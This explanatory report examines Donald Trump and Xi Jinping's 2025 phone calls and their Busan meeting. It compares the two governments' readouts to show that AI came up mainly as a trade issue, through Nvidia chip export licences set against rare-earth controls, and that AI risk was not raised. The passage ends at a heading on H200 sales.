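# Trump–Xi contacts in 2025 and the place of AI in US–China diplomacy

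## Background: chips, rare earths and earlier US–China talks on AI

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the presidents of the United States and China, spoke by phone four times in 2025 and met once, in Busan, South Korea, on 30 October. Companies in their two countries build the world's most capable artificial intelligence (AI) systems, so an international rule against serious harm from AI would need both governments' support. Such harm could come from misuse, accidents, or systems that escape human control. But in 2025 the two leaders dealt with AI mainly as a trade issue. Observers disagree about whether a relationship built on deals makes binding rules on AI risk more or less likely.

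Each side had leverage in the negotiations. The United States controls sales of the best AI chips, and China controls most of the supply of rare earths, metals that modern industry cannot easily do without.

### AI chips and export licences

An AI chip is a processor that does huge numbers of simple multiplications and additions at once. Developers train a model by feeding it data and adjusting billions of internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its predictions. By a common rule of thumb, training takes six operations per parameter for every token (a word or a piece of one). Meta's Llama 3.1, a large model from 2024, has 405 billion parameters and was trained on about 15.6 trillion tokens, which required roughly 3.8 × 10²⁵ operations. Nvidia's H100, a leading chip of that time, performs perhaps 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second in practice. At that rate, the training would take one H100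 about 3,000 years, or ten weeks with 16,000 of them, about the number Meta used.

The number of chips matters as much as their quality, and a shortage slows a country's AI developers without stopping them. A company with a few hundred chips can adapt or run someone else's model, but it cannot train a rival to the strongest models quickly enough to be useful. More efficient methods reduce the computing needed, but companies with more chips can use those methods too.

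Nvidia, an American company, designs most of the leading AI chips, and factories in Taiwan make them. The US Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security can apply its rules to those factories because the manufacturers depend on American technology. Since October 2022, the bureau has widened its controls "in fits and starts" to limit the computing power that Chinese companies can obtain for frontier AI, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

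An exporter first classifies the chip, mainly by its total processing performance. This score is the chip's speed, in trillions of operations a second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 scores about 15,800. The October 2023 rules set the main threshold at 4,800, and Nvidia designed the H20, a weaker chip for the Chinese market, to score about 2,400. The H200 has the H100's processor with more memory, and the later Blackwell chips are faster. The exporter then checks the destination, the buyer and the intended use. If any of these triggers a licence requirement, the exporter applies to the bureau, which consults other departments and then refuses, approves, or approves with conditions.

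Much depends on the policy officials use to review an application. Under a "presumption of denial", they refuse it unless the applicant can overcome that presumption, while case-by-case review has no such default. In January 2026 the bureau moved some AI chips bound for China from a presumption of denial to case-by-case review, with strict conditions, according to the law firm Morgan Lewis's *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026). The Congressional Research Service's *U.S. Export Controls and China* found that narrow technical thresholds and case-by-case approvals appeared to help some American technology reach Chinese firms on a US restricted list.

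Chinese companies can also get computing power without buying chips, by renting it from data centres in third countries. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 addresses this. According to Morrison Foerster, exporters now need a licence for advanced chips if they know the chips will go to a data centre that provides Chinese-headquartered companies with more than 12 million points of processing performance, equivalent to about 760 H100s.

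The bureau can make such changes by rule, without a vote in Congress. In January 2025, in the last days of Joe Biden's presidency, it issued a worldwide licensing scheme for AI chips. Four months later, under Trump, it announced that it would not enforce the scheme. A president can therefore easily offer chip access in a negotiation and just as easily withdraw it, so a Chinese negotiator has to give the offer less weight.

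### Rare earths

Rare earths are seventeen metallic elements. Most are fairly common in the ground, but they occur together and are so chemically similar that separating them takes hundreds of repeated steps and leaves toxic waste. China built up its refining industry over decades while plants elsewhere closed. It now refines roughly nine-tenths of the world's supply and makes a similar share of the strongest permanent magnets, which are used in electric motors, wind turbines, fighter jets and guided missiles.

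Beijing also uses export licences as a tool. In April 2025, during a tariff fight with Washington, China began to require licences for seven rare earths and for magnets that contain them. Deliveries slowed, and in May Ford closed a car plant in Chicago for a week because it was short of magnets. In October China announced much wider rules, which would have covered some goods made abroad with Chinese rare earths, much as US rules cover chips made in Taiwan. It suspended those wider rules after the Busan meeting.

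Export controls on chips and rare earths work only while the buyer cannot buy elsewhere. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Act of 2018* notes that American controls may fail where foreign suppliers offer the same goods. Each time one country uses its controls, it gives the other a reason to fund its own supply.

Rare-earth controls do damage faster than chip controls, which favours China in a short trade dispute. A car factory without rare-earth magnets stops within weeks, whereas an AI developer that cannot buy new chips keeps the ones it has and falls behind gradually.

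### Which promises bind

Governments make promises to one another in several legal forms, and the form affects what it means to say that the United States and China have "agreed" on AI.

A political statement records what leaders believe or intend and creates no legal duty. Biden and Xi made one in Lima, Peru, in November 2024, affirming that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. An executive agreement is legally binding, but a US president can conclude one without the two-thirds Senate vote that the Constitution requires for a treaty. Jimmy Carter and Deng Xiaoping signed one on science and technology in January 1979, and the two governments renewed it for five years in December 2024. A ratified treaty is also legally binding. Both countries ratified the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1997, which bans chemical weapons and provides for inspections to verify compliance.

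Executive agreements and ratified treaties both count as binding because both have force under international law; they differ in American constitutional procedure. The science agreement is binding, but it mostly sets terms for optional cooperation. A binding rule on AI risk would need legal force and would also have to limit or require specific conduct. A binding agreement need not be permanent, since a country can leave the Chemical Weapons Convention, for example, on 90 days' notice.

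Much of what the two governments have discussed on AI falls under what diplomats call confidence-building measures. Lonergan (2026), in *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, defines these as voluntary, non-binding steps that make rivals more transparent to each other and reduce the risk of accidental escalation. Hotlines and regular talks are typical. Such measures can be useful, and they are easier to agree on than a treaty because they don't limit either side's capabilities.

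### Readouts and the Biden–Xi record

Reporters rarely see more than the opening minutes of a leaders' meeting, and governments do not normally publish transcripts. Instead, each side issues a readout, its own summary of what the leaders discussed, often within hours. Each government chooses what to include and writes partly for a domestic audience, so outsiders learn what happened mainly by comparing the two readouts. Points that appear in both are fairly reliable. If a point appears in only one, the other leader may have rejected it, or the other government may have preferred not to publicize it.

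Biden and Xi reached their first agreement on AI on 15 November 2023 at Woodside, near San Francisco. They agreed to hold government talks, but the two sides did not publicly agree on their purpose. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2023), the leaders "affirmed the need to address the risks of advanced AI systems" through the talks. The Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden* (2023) lists the talks with counternarcotics and other dialogues but does not mention AI risk. It presents AI as a field for cooperation, alongside climate change.

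The leaders set no date and published no agenda, and the Carnegie Endowment (2023) called the result a "modest deliverable". Xi also used the meeting to object to American export controls, which, according to the Chinese account, "seriously hurt China's legitimate interests". US–China talks therefore covered both chips and AI safety well before Trump returned to office.

The talks took five months to arrange. According to Martina and Hunnicutt's Reuters report *US, China meet in Geneva to discuss AI risks*, the two foreign ministers agreed to them in Beijing in April 2024. Officials met in Geneva on 14 May. US officials quoted in Breaking Defense's *US, China will meet in Geneva this week to discuss 'AI Risk'* (2024) wanted only an exchange of views on technical risks, with no joint statement, and said "our technology protection policies are not up for negotiation".

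The Chinese delegation wanted to object to those policies. Its readout, translated by Geopolitechs, a newsletter on Chinese technology policy, records a "stern stance" on US restrictions in AI and a wish for the United Nations to lead on global rules. According to the readout, both sides recognised that AI carries risks as well as opportunities and reaffirmed what their leaders had agreed at Woodside. The White House's *Statement from NSC Spokesperson Adrienne Watson on the U.S.-PRC Talks* (2024) records American concern about misuse of AI, including by China. Neither account contains a new commitment.

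In August 2024 the two governments agreed to arrange a second round of AI talks, according to a Chinese press release translated in Geopolitechs' *China and the US agreed to hold the 2nd intergovernmental dialogue*. The second round did not take place under Biden.

Explanations for the failure vary. Ryan Hass, a former White House official, called the Geneva meeting "shambolic" in the Brookings Institution podcast *From Geneva* (2026) and blamed poor preparation, saying the delegations arrived with different ideas of the agenda and of what they could achieve. The Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* puts more weight on who took part. Generalist diplomats and White House staff ran the channel, and neither government had a body with both the skill to test advanced models and the authority to act on the results.

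Both accounts are plausible, but better staff work would not have settled the dispute over chips, because one side had ruled out discussing the subject on which the other most wanted progress. A week after the meeting, the Singapore research school RSIS (2024) doubted that anyone could fully separate talks on AI from the rest of the relationship, and little has happened since to suggest otherwise.

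Biden and Xi met for the last time as presidents in Lima on 16 November 2024. According to the White House's *Readout of President Joe Biden's Meeting with President Xi Jinping* (2024), they affirmed the need to address the risks of AI systems and make them safer. They also agreed on the need for "human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons" and called for prudence in developing AI for military use.

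China's first version, the Chinese Foreign Ministry's *President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Joe Biden in Lima* (2024), includes the nuclear sentence but omits the other two points. An analysis from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, noted that the nuclear sentence came at the end of the main text and took this as a possible sign of reluctance, since earlier reports had described American pressure on China to agree. That may be right. However, the ministry's fuller account, *An Overview of the Meeting Between Chinese and US Presidents in Lima* (2024), published the same day, includes the other two points in nearly the American wording, which suggests that an omission from a single readout is weak evidence that Xi rejected a point.

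China had never made the nuclear statement before, as New Hampshire Public Radio's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024) reported. The statement covers only the decision to use nuclear weapons, which is narrower than later summaries suggest. Sandia National Laboratories' *Challenges and Opportunities for US China Collaboration on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2025), for instance, says the two presidents agreed not to give AI control of nuclear weapons systems. The statement leaves each country free to use AI in early warning, targeting or the advice given to a president with minutes to decide. It does not define human control or provide a way to verify compliance. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, presented it as a starting point that military channels would have to develop.

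Two months later Trump took office. According to the Asia Society, neither the Geneva channel nor the State Department post whose holder had helped lead the American delegation survived the change of administration. The Lima statement had no expiry date and needed no staff, and in mid-2026 the Asia Society still considered it the only concrete understanding on AI between the two countries. China's readout of Xi's visit to Washington in September 2026 includes a broader statement that AI must stay under human control, which Lonergan reads as an echo of Lima.

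## What the two leaders said about AI in 2025

In the public record of Trump and Xi's five contacts in 2025, AI comes up only at their meeting in Busan. Trump told reporters afterward that they had discussed sales of Nvidia chips. China's readout doesn't mention chips, but it says Xi named AI as a field in which the two countries could work together. Neither side's account of any of the five contacts mentions AI risk.

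After each contact, China's foreign ministry published a formal readout. Trump usually gave his own account in a post on his social media platform, Truth Social, often no longer than a paragraph. Biden's staff had written fuller readouts that went through the subjects in turn, so an omission from one of Trump's posts is weaker evidence that a subject wasn't discussed than an omission from a Biden readout.

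The number of calls between Trump and Xi is fairly certain. At Busan, Xi said the two had spoken by phone three times, according to KXCV (2025), an American public radio station. Both sides had reported the same number by then. In April, Trump had told *Time* magazine that Xi had phoned him, but Beijing denied it.

### Three calls before Busan

Trump phoned Xi on 17 January, three days before his inauguration. Hours later, the Supreme Court upheld a law that in effect banned TikTok, the Chinese-owned video app (Ni, 2025, *Trump and China's Xi speak by phone*). *Xi and Trump Speak Via Phone*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, an American think tank, describes the call as probably the leaders' first direct contact since Trump left office in 2021.

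Trump's post, which CFR quotes, lists trade, TikTok, fentanyl (a synthetic opioid that traffickers make with Chinese chemicals) and "many other subjects". The Chinese foreign ministry's *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President-Elect Donald J. Trump* (2025) covers Taiwan, trade, Ukraine and the Israeli–Palestinian conflict. Trade is the only subject named in both, and neither mentions AI or chips.

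According to the Chinese readout, the leaders also agreed to set up "a channel of strategic communication" for major issues. The readout includes no details about who would run it or which issues it would handle. Neither side suggested using it for AI, though AI might have been a natural candidate because the 2024 Geneva talks were not going to continue under Trump.

Trump and Xi next spoke on 5 June, when their countries were accusing each other of jeopardising a tariff deal that negotiators had struck in Geneva in May. The day before the call, Trump had posted that Xi was "extremely hard to make a deal with", according to The Star's *Trump says call with Xi produced ‘very positive conclusion’* (2025). The call was their first publicly reported conversation since Trump took office, as CFR noted, and it lasted about an hour and a half, according to Michigan Public (2025).

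In his post, Trump described the conversation as "almost entirely on trade". He said there should be no more questions about rare earths, and that he and Xi had not discussed Ukraine or Iran. Ruling out subjects this way is unusually helpful, because outsiders can normally see only that an account omits a subject, not whether it came up. Trump did not say whether they had discussed AI or chips. The US government's archive entry, the Office of the Federal Register's *Statement on the President's Telephone Conversation With President Xi Jinping of China* (2025), indexes the post under trade and critical minerals, with no heading for AI. The index also lists the treasury secretary, the commerce secretary and the trade representative, whom Trump was sending to the next round of trade talks. The Commerce Department runs chip export controls, so those talks could easily have covered AI chips. AI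 safety would have been further from the officials' usual work.

In China's readout of the June call, Xi asks the United States to "remove the negative measures taken against China", a phrase that may refer to chips (International Department of the Chinese Communist Party's Central Committee, *President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump*, 2025). The readout does not list the measures, but three days earlier China's Commerce Ministry had publicly complained about new American guidance on AI chips, a halt to sales of chip-design software, and plans to revoke Chinese students' visas. According to the readout, Trump said that the United States loves to have Chinese students, which sounds like a reply to the complaint about visas. Xi may well have raised the chip guidance too, but as a trade restriction. The readout also names fields in which the two governments should communicate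 more (foreign affairs, the economy and trade, the military, and law enforcement), and AI is not among them.

The third call, on 19 September, was mainly about TikTok. That week negotiators had unveiled a framework for moving control of the app's American operations from ByteDance, its Chinese parent, to a group of American investors, according to Bloomberg's *Trump, Xi Call Underway as They Aim to Finalize TikTok Deal* (2025).

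Even the length of this call is uncertain. TVB News' *Trump, Xi make progress on TikTok deal, discuss trade in phone call* (2025) reports that it lasted nearly two hours, while KPAX's *Trump describes call with Xi as ‘productive’ amid ongoing TikTok negotiations* reports more than three. The longer figure cannot be right, because Bloomberg, citing the White House, has the call starting at 8 a.m. in Washington, and the Chinese readout is timestamped less than three hours later, at the equivalent of 10:58 a.m. there. The readout is reproduced in Wang's *Chinese readout of Xi-Trump phone call on Friday* (2025).

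Trump's post, printed in LiveNOW from FOX's *President Trump says call with Xi was 'productive'*, lists trade, fentanyl, the war in Ukraine and TikTok. Xi discusses TikTok, asks for fair treatment of Chinese investors and warns against "unilateral trade restrictions" in the account by Xinhua, the state news agency, *Xi says China, U.S. can achieve mutual success, shared prosperity* (2025). That warning could cover chip controls, but the text does not name them. Froman and Doshi, in *Trump, Xi, and the Making of a Presidential Phone Call*, thought it notable that neither side mentioned chip exports to China, given how much attention they were getting at the time.

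Both accounts of the call present TikTok as a question of ownership rather than AI. One could still argue that the leaders were already bargaining over an AI product, because TikTok relies on a recommendation algorithm, a machine-learning system that chooses each user's next video. China has restricted exports of such algorithms since 2020.

The two sides' accounts of the TikTok exchange differ. Trump thanked Xi for "the TikTok approval". In the Chinese text, Xi says only that he respects the company's wishes and would welcome a solution that complies with Chinese law. Six weeks later, China's Commerce Ministry was still promising only to work with Washington to "properly resolve" the matter, according to Kurtenbach (2025), in *Trump boasts after ‘amazing’ meeting with Xi*. Trump had reported as settled something that Beijing regarded as open, which is a reason for some care with his account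 of chips at Busan.

Rush Doshi, who prepared several of Biden's calls with Xi, told Michael Froman that staff on both sides negotiate when the leaders will speak and what they will discuss, sometimes over weeks or months, and that each side drafts talking points. A subject is therefore less likely to come up if no official pushes for it. Doshi added that leaders, especially Trump, still talk about whatever they like.

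### Busan, 30 October

The day before the meeting, Trump called Nvidia's Blackwell AI chip "super-duper" and said he might speak to Xi about it, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Despite expectations, Trump did not discuss Nvidia’s Blackwell chip with Xi*. The remark probably helped Nvidia become the first company worth $5 trillion.

Trump seems to have been serious about discussing Blackwell chips with Xi. Wei, Ramkumar and Whelan (2025) reported in the *Wall Street Journal* article *Trump officials torpedoed Nvidia’s push to export AI chips to China* that Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive, had asked Trump to allow Blackwell sales to China. Trump wanted to take the request to Xi but dropped the idea when his aides opposed it. According to The Decoder, a technology news site, Marco Rubio, the secretary of state, and others warned that the chips would strengthen China's AI data centres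 and that China could ultimately use the technology against the United States. They were worried about a stronger rival rather than accidents or systems that escape human control. No official account of Busan mentions this dispute, although it probably did more than anything else to determine what Trump said about AI there.

The leaders met in a reception hall at an air base beside Busan's airport, on the sidelines of an Asia-Pacific summit. Their first in-person meeting in six years lasted an hour and 40 minutes. In his opening remarks, Xi praised Trump as a peacemaker in Gaza and on the Thai-Cambodian border, according to Asia Business Daily's *Opening Remarks at U.S.-China Summit*.

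*President Xi Jinping Meets with U.S. President Donald J. Trump in Busan* (2025), published by China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, is the fullest official account of the conversation and mentions AI once. Xi sees "good potential" for the two countries to work together on illegal immigration, telecom fraud, money laundering, artificial intelligence and infectious disease. He asks the "competent departments" to strengthen their dialogue and exchanges.

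AI's place in that list is ambiguous. Xi could have been classing it as a shared danger, since the other four items are cross-border problems that police, bank regulators or health officials in both countries want to contain. He could equally have meant joint research or easier trade. The ministry had also listed AI as a field for cooperation after Woodside in 2023, without mentioning risk, and the Busan text does not attach "risk" or "safety" to the term. Xi's sentence commits China to very little, and a later negotiator could cite it to support almost any proposal.

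The readout also contains no sign that Trump took up the idea. It lists Xi's remarks, Trump's remarks and what "the two presidents agreed" separately, and AI appears only in Xi's remarks. The points listed as agreed are closer ties in areas such as trade and energy, and more contact between the two countries' citizens. Trump's part is mostly compliments and good wishes for the summits that each country would host in 2026, so it does not show whether he replied to Xi's idea.

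Trump posted a written account of the meeting, *Statement on the President's Meeting with President Xi Jinping of China* (Trump, 2025). It covers soybeans and other farm goods, rare earths, fentanyl and a possible sale of Alaskan oil and gas, but not AI or chips.

The public knows that Trump and Xi discussed chips because a reporter asked Trump about them on the flight home. "We did discuss chips", he answered, according to Senate Democrats' transcript, *President Trump Speaks to Reporters on Board Air Force One* (2025). He said that the Chinese would talk to Nvidia and others about "taking chips", and that he would himself speak to Jensen Huang, Nvidia's chief executive.

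The reporter then asked whether Trump would authorise exports of "the downgraded Blackwell chips", meaning a weaker version that Nvidia was developing for China. "We're not talking about the Blackwell", Trump replied, adding that it had come out the day before, although Nvidia had announced Blackwell in March 2024. It was unclear whether he was also ruling out the weaker version. Jamieson Greer, the trade representative, interjected that the Blackwell chips "of course, weren't discussed" and that the American side had focused on China's rare-earth controls. Bloomberg's *Trump Says Nvidia Chip Talks With Xi Didn’t Cover Blackwell* (2025) took the remarks to mean that the leaders had talked about Nvidia's access to China in general.

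Trump also described his government's role as he saw it. He had told Xi that chip purchases were "really between you and NVIDIA", with the United States as "the, uh, arbitrator or the referee". This is wrong as a description of American law, because Nvidia needed a licence from Trump's Commerce Department, which made Washington a party to any sale.

That description fit the H20 better, since Washington already allowed Nvidia to sell it. According to Free Malaysia Today, Chinese regulators had questioned whether the H20 posed a security risk and had cautioned companies against buying it. Huang said that week that China had made it "very clear" that it did not want Nvidia there. The next step on the H20 was therefore up to China and Nvidia, while the next step on Blackwell was up to Trump, who had just decided not to take it.

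Trump used the word "AI" once, near the end of his remarks, when he said Xi had congratulated him on the money flowing into the United States for car plants, AI and other things. The official archive files the exchange under "Artificial intelligence and other emerging technologies", though the relevant passages are about chip sales and investment (Office of the Federal Register, *Remarks and an Exchange With Reporters Aboard Air Force One*, 2025).

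When reporters pressed Trump on nuclear weapons, he did not connect the subject to AI, and no reporter asked him to. Just before the meeting, he had announced that the United States would resume nuclear testing. On the plane, he said he would like to see "denuclearization", that he was discussing it with Russia, and that China would join if anything came of it.

*President Donald J. Trump Strikes Deal on Economic and Trade Relations* (2025), a White House fact sheet on the Busan deal, has several items on semiconductors but none on AI or Nvidia. Most concern ordinary trade, such as exports of older types of chip from the Chinese factories of Nexperia, a Dutch company, and an end to Chinese investigations of American chip firms. The item closest to AI is a one-year suspension of the affiliates rule, which extended American export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms already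 under those restrictions.

The Chinese readout does not mention chips, and nothing the American side published mentions AI cooperation. The Chinese omission gives no reason to doubt Trump's statement that the two men talked about chips, because the ministry's text names no goods at all, not even soybeans or rare earths, which were at the centre of the deal. Beijing may not have wanted to show Xi discussing Nvidia chips while its regulators were steering companies towards Huawei and other Chinese suppliers, but the omission is weak evidence of that.

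### The November call

Trump and Xi's last call of 2025 was on 24 November, during a quarrel between China and Japan. Earlier that month Sanae Takaichi, Japan's new prime minister, had told parliament that a crisis over Taiwan could threaten Japan's survival, a finding that could allow her to mobilise its forces. *Xi Jinping calls Trump to talk Taiwan* (2025), by the research firm Trivium China, presents Xi as having initiated the call, but Scott Bessent, the US treasury secretary, said Trump had. Geopolitechs' *Xi and Trump discussed Taiwan, ‘fascism and militarism,’ and the Russia–Ukraine conflict* includes Bessent's interview and both sides' accounts of the call, neither of which gives its length.

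*President Xi Jinping Speaks with U.S. President Donald J. Trump* (2025), the Chinese Foreign Ministry's readout of the call, covers Taiwan, Ukraine and the follow-up to the Busan meeting. Xi repeats a wish to "lengthen the list of cooperation", a phrase he had used at Busan, but this time the readout does not specify what is on the list. Trump's post covers Ukraine, fentanyl, soybeans and other farm products, and announces an exchange of visits in 2026, but omits Taiwan. "Now we can set our sights on the big picture," he wrote, without saying what that included. *Under The Threshold, Over the Telephone* (2025), from the Takshashila Institution, an Indian think tank, compared the two accounts that day. Washington had not issued a press note by then, so Trump's post was the only American version.

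This time a third government also gave an account. Trump telephoned Takaichi the next morning, Japanese time, and according to Japan's summary he briefed her on US–China relations. The summary does not mention AI or chips, and Takaichi declined to give reporters specifics, so it is a weak check on the other two accounts.

### How much the published record can show

The table groups the accounts by whether they describe AI as something to sell, an area for cooperation, or a danger. It also includes trade references that might have covered AI without naming it.

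| Contact | AI as commerce | AI as cooperation | AI as risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Call, 17 January | Not named. Trump lists TikTok | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Call, 5 June | Not named. Xi objects to "negative measures" | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Call, 19 September | Not named. Both discuss TikTok; Xi warns against trade restrictions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
| Busan, 30 October | Trump says they discussed Nvidia chips, but not Blackwell | Xi lists AI among areas for joint work | Not mentioned |
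| Call, 24 November | Not mentioned | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |

A subject's absence from one side's account is weak evidence that the leaders didn't discuss it, because both sides left things out all year. China mentioned Taiwan in its readouts of three of the four calls, but Trump never mentioned it in his posts about them. He mentioned fentanyl in his posts about three of the calls, though it appears in none of China's readouts.

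Neither government's account of any of the five contacts mentions AI risk. This is better evidence than an omission from only one account, since both governments would have had to leave the subject out. China's omission is the stronger evidence of the two. Trump's posts are short, and two of them include "many other subjects" or "etc." in their lists of subjects, so they could have left out almost anything. China's readouts are longer, and in July China had proposed a world organisation for AI cooperation. If Xi had pressed Trump on the dangers of AI, the foreign ministry would have had good reason to publicise it. Most likely, neither leader made AI risk a significant topic in 2025, although one of them could have raised it in passing.

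The accounts of Trump and Xi's contacts in 2025 contain nothing on AI as specific as the sentence on nuclear weapons that Xi and Biden agreed to in Lima in 2024.

Formal accounts can leave out much of what leaders discuss. Trump's post, the White House fact sheet and the Chinese readout all omit the chip discussion at Busan, which might have stayed private if a reporter hadn't asked about it. Nobody on the plane asked Trump whether he and Xi had talked about AI safety, so he had no similar prompt to disclose any discussion of it.

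The leaders also communicated outside the five contacts. On 8 December, when Trump announced he would let Nvidia sell its H200 chip to approved customers in China, he said he had informed Xi and that Xi had "responded positively". Neither government had published a readout of that exchange.

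## How AI chips became part of the trade bargaining

Trump's H200 announcement in December 2025 was the fourth change in eight months to the terms on which Nvidia could sell AI chips to China. His government had stopped sales of the weaker H20 in April, agreed to allow them again in July, and asked for a share of the revenue in August. Officials justified the April decision on national security grounds, but by July they were describing the H20 as part of a trade deal.

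### The H20: blocked in April, allowed in July

On 9 April 2025 the US government told Nvidia that it would need a licence to sell its H20 chip in China. Five days later it added that the requirement would last indefinitely. The government said it was concerned that the chips could end up in a Chinese supercomputer.

The H20 stays under the 2023 limit on processing performance, which did not restrict memory speed. A chip generating text has to read the model's parameters from memory repeatedly, so fast memory often matters more than fast arithmetic. The H20 can read about 4 terabytes a second, roughly a fifth more than the H100. It was therefore good for running models, though poor for training them. The April requirement covered the H20 and any other chip that matched its memory speed or the speed of its links to other chips.

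The security argument was plausible, and people outside the trade negotiations had been making it for months. But the decision came five days after China began to require licences for seven rare earths, and in the same week that tariffs on both sides passed 100%, so Beijing had good reason to see it as part of the trade dispute.

Nvidia had sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter before the requirement took effect. It then took a $4.5 billion charge, mainly for stock it could no longer sell, and expected to lose about $8 billion in sales the following quarter.

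Negotiators agreed a tariff truce in Geneva in May. In London in June they agreed a framework under which China would speed up rare-earth licences and the United States would drop some of its recent restrictions. In early July Washington lifted its curbs on chip-design software. On 14 July Nvidia announced that the government had assured it of H20 licences.

Howard Lutnick, the commerce secretary, said that the administration had put the H20 in the trade deal "with the magnets". Scott Bessent, the treasury secretary, called it a "negotiating chip" that American negotiators had used in Geneva and London. Both may have exaggerated what the United States got in return for the H20. China had already begun to approve more magnet exports in June, and Nvidia's Jensen Huang had lobbied Trump in person shortly before the reversal. Still, two cabinet members had now said publicly that the United States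 would trade a security control, and Chinese negotiators could reasonably ask for concessions on others.

### A 15% share of very few sales

The Commerce Department began issuing H20 licences in August, after Huang agreed to give the US government 15% of the revenue from sales in China. AMD, a rival American chip designer, accepted the same terms for its own China chip. Trump called the H20 "obsolete" and told reporters that he had asked for 20% but Huang had bargained him down.

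The arrangement was legally doubtful because the US Constitution forbids taxes on exports, and the 2018 law behind the export-control system forbids fees for considering a licence application. At the end of August, Nvidia told investors that officials expected at least 15% but had published no regulation requiring it.

By then Beijing was discouraging the purchases. On 31 July its internet regulator had summoned Nvidia to explain whether the H20 contained a "backdoor", a hidden means of remote access or shutdown. Nvidia denied that it did. Officials then pressed Chinese technology companies to justify ordering H20s instead of Chinese chips. The regulator's worry may have been real, since some American lawmakers wanted exported chips to report their location. But in September it told companies to stop buying another Nvidia chip made for China, which looks more like support for domestic chipmakers.

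In the quarter that ended in late October, Nvidia sold about $50 million of H20s. Even if all of them went to China, Washington's 15% share would have been about $7.5 million. Washington had given up a security restriction that Beijing was not eager to have lifted, at least for this chip.

### Escalation before Busan

On 29 September the Commerce Department issued the affiliates rule. Until then, American export restrictions applied to a listed company but not automatically to its subsidiaries, so a listed firm could buy through a subsidiary that officials had not yet identified. The new rule extended the restrictions to any company at least 50% owned by listed firms, counting their stakes together. If one listed firm owned 30% of a company and another owned 25%, that company was now restricted too. The rule immediately covered thousands more companies, and exporters had to trace who owned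 their customers.

China replied on 9 October with its widest export controls yet. It added five rare earths to the seven it already controlled. From 1 December, companies anywhere in the world would have needed a Chinese licence to export listed goods if Chinese rare earths made up at least 0.1% of their value. China also added controls on some industrial diamonds and lithium battery technology, according to AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026).

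Two categories in these rules concerned AI directly: the manufacture of advanced chips, and AI research with potential military uses. Chinese officials would have reviewed license applications in both categories case by case. In effect, this would have given Beijing some influence over the factories in Taiwan and South Korea that supply American AI companies.

Chinese officials presented the measures as an answer to American restrictions, including the affiliates rule. The timing fits, but the explanation is probably incomplete. China announced the measures only ten days after the affiliates rule, and eight of those days were a public holiday in China. Rules this detailed must have been in preparation for much longer, so the affiliates rule more likely affected the timing of their use than caused Beijing to write them.

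On 10 October Trump threatened a further 100% tariff on Chinese goods from 1 November, along with export controls on "any and all critical software". American share prices fell sharply that day. Neither measure took effect. Negotiators met in Kuala Lumpur on 25 and 26 October, and Bessent said afterwards that he expected China to delay its rare-earth rules and that the tariff was no longer under consideration.

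### What Busan suspended

The published Busan terms mostly returned both countries to their mid-September positions. The table lists the terms on export controls and related measures. It follows the White House fact sheet, except for the separate Chinese ban on selling three minerals to the United States. The later dates come from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates* (2026), from AsiaOne, and from Open Magazine's *China extends critical mineral export restrictions suspension to US until January 2027* (2026).

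| Measure | Terms after Busan | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| China's controls of 9 October 2025 | Suspended worldwide for one year | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| China's 2024 ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the US | Suspended until 27 November 2026 | Suspended until 27 January 2027 |
| China's April 2025 licence requirement for seven rare earths | In force; China to issue general licences for US users and their suppliers | In force |
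| China's retaliatory listings of US companies since 4 March 2025 | China to suspend or remove them | No end date in the fact sheet |
| China's investigations of US chip companies | China to end them | No end date in the fact sheet |
| US affiliates rule | Suspended for one year from 10 November 2025 | Suspended until 10 January 2027 |
| US restrictions on companies listed by name | Not part of the deal | In force |
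| US limits on AI chips | Not part of the deal | In force, with changes in January and November 2026 |

The White House claimed more than these terms support. Its summary says China agreed to "effectively eliminate" its current and proposed controls on rare earths and other critical minerals. The detailed terms contain only a one-year suspension and a promise of general licences, which let an exporter make many shipments under one approval. The fact sheet calls this the "de facto removal" of Chinese controls imposed since 2023, but exporters would still need a licence, and the ministry that issues it can let it lapse.

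Unlike a repeal, a suspension also expires if nobody acts. The affiliates rule is still part of American regulations, and it will apply again unless the bureau extends the suspension, which it can do without public consultation. China's October controls work the same way. Each government therefore has to renew its own concession, and can see what the other does before deciding.

The terms do not cover AI chips, so the United States did not promise to sell any or to refrain from new chip controls, and China did not promise to let its companies buy from Nvidia. The most closely related term is that China will end its investigations into American chip companies, which could include an antitrust case against Nvidia.

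### The Blackwell chip that Trump did not offer

Trump could have offered China a better chip at Busan. Nvidia had been developing the B30A, a version of Blackwell for China with about half the computing power of Nvidia's best model at the time. In August, Trump had said he might allow a Blackwell chip with its performance reduced by "30% to 50%".

Huang was the main advocate. He argued that American controls had handed the Chinese market to Huawei, and that Nvidia needed Chinese revenue and Chinese developers to stay ahead. He said in October that Nvidia's share of the Chinese market for advanced AI chips had fallen from 95% to zero.

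Rubio led the opposition to the sale, and Lutnick and Greer also advised against it, according to the *Wall Street Journal* report by Wei and colleagues. Lutnick had defended the H20 sales in July and Greer was negotiating the trade deal, so they objected to selling this particular chip rather than to all chip sales to China.

The technical case against the B30A was strong. Halving a chip's computing power does little to limit a buyer who can afford twice as many, because AI developers already train models by linking thousands of chips together. Two B30As would have done about the same work as one full Blackwell, with some loss from the extra connections. The H20, however, was so far behind that buying enough of them to match a Blackwell would have been expensive.

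Trump kept to the decision after Busan. In an interview broadcast on 2 November, he said the United States would not let others have its most advanced chips. Two days later, the White House said it had no plans to sell Blackwell chips to China.

### The H200, for 25%

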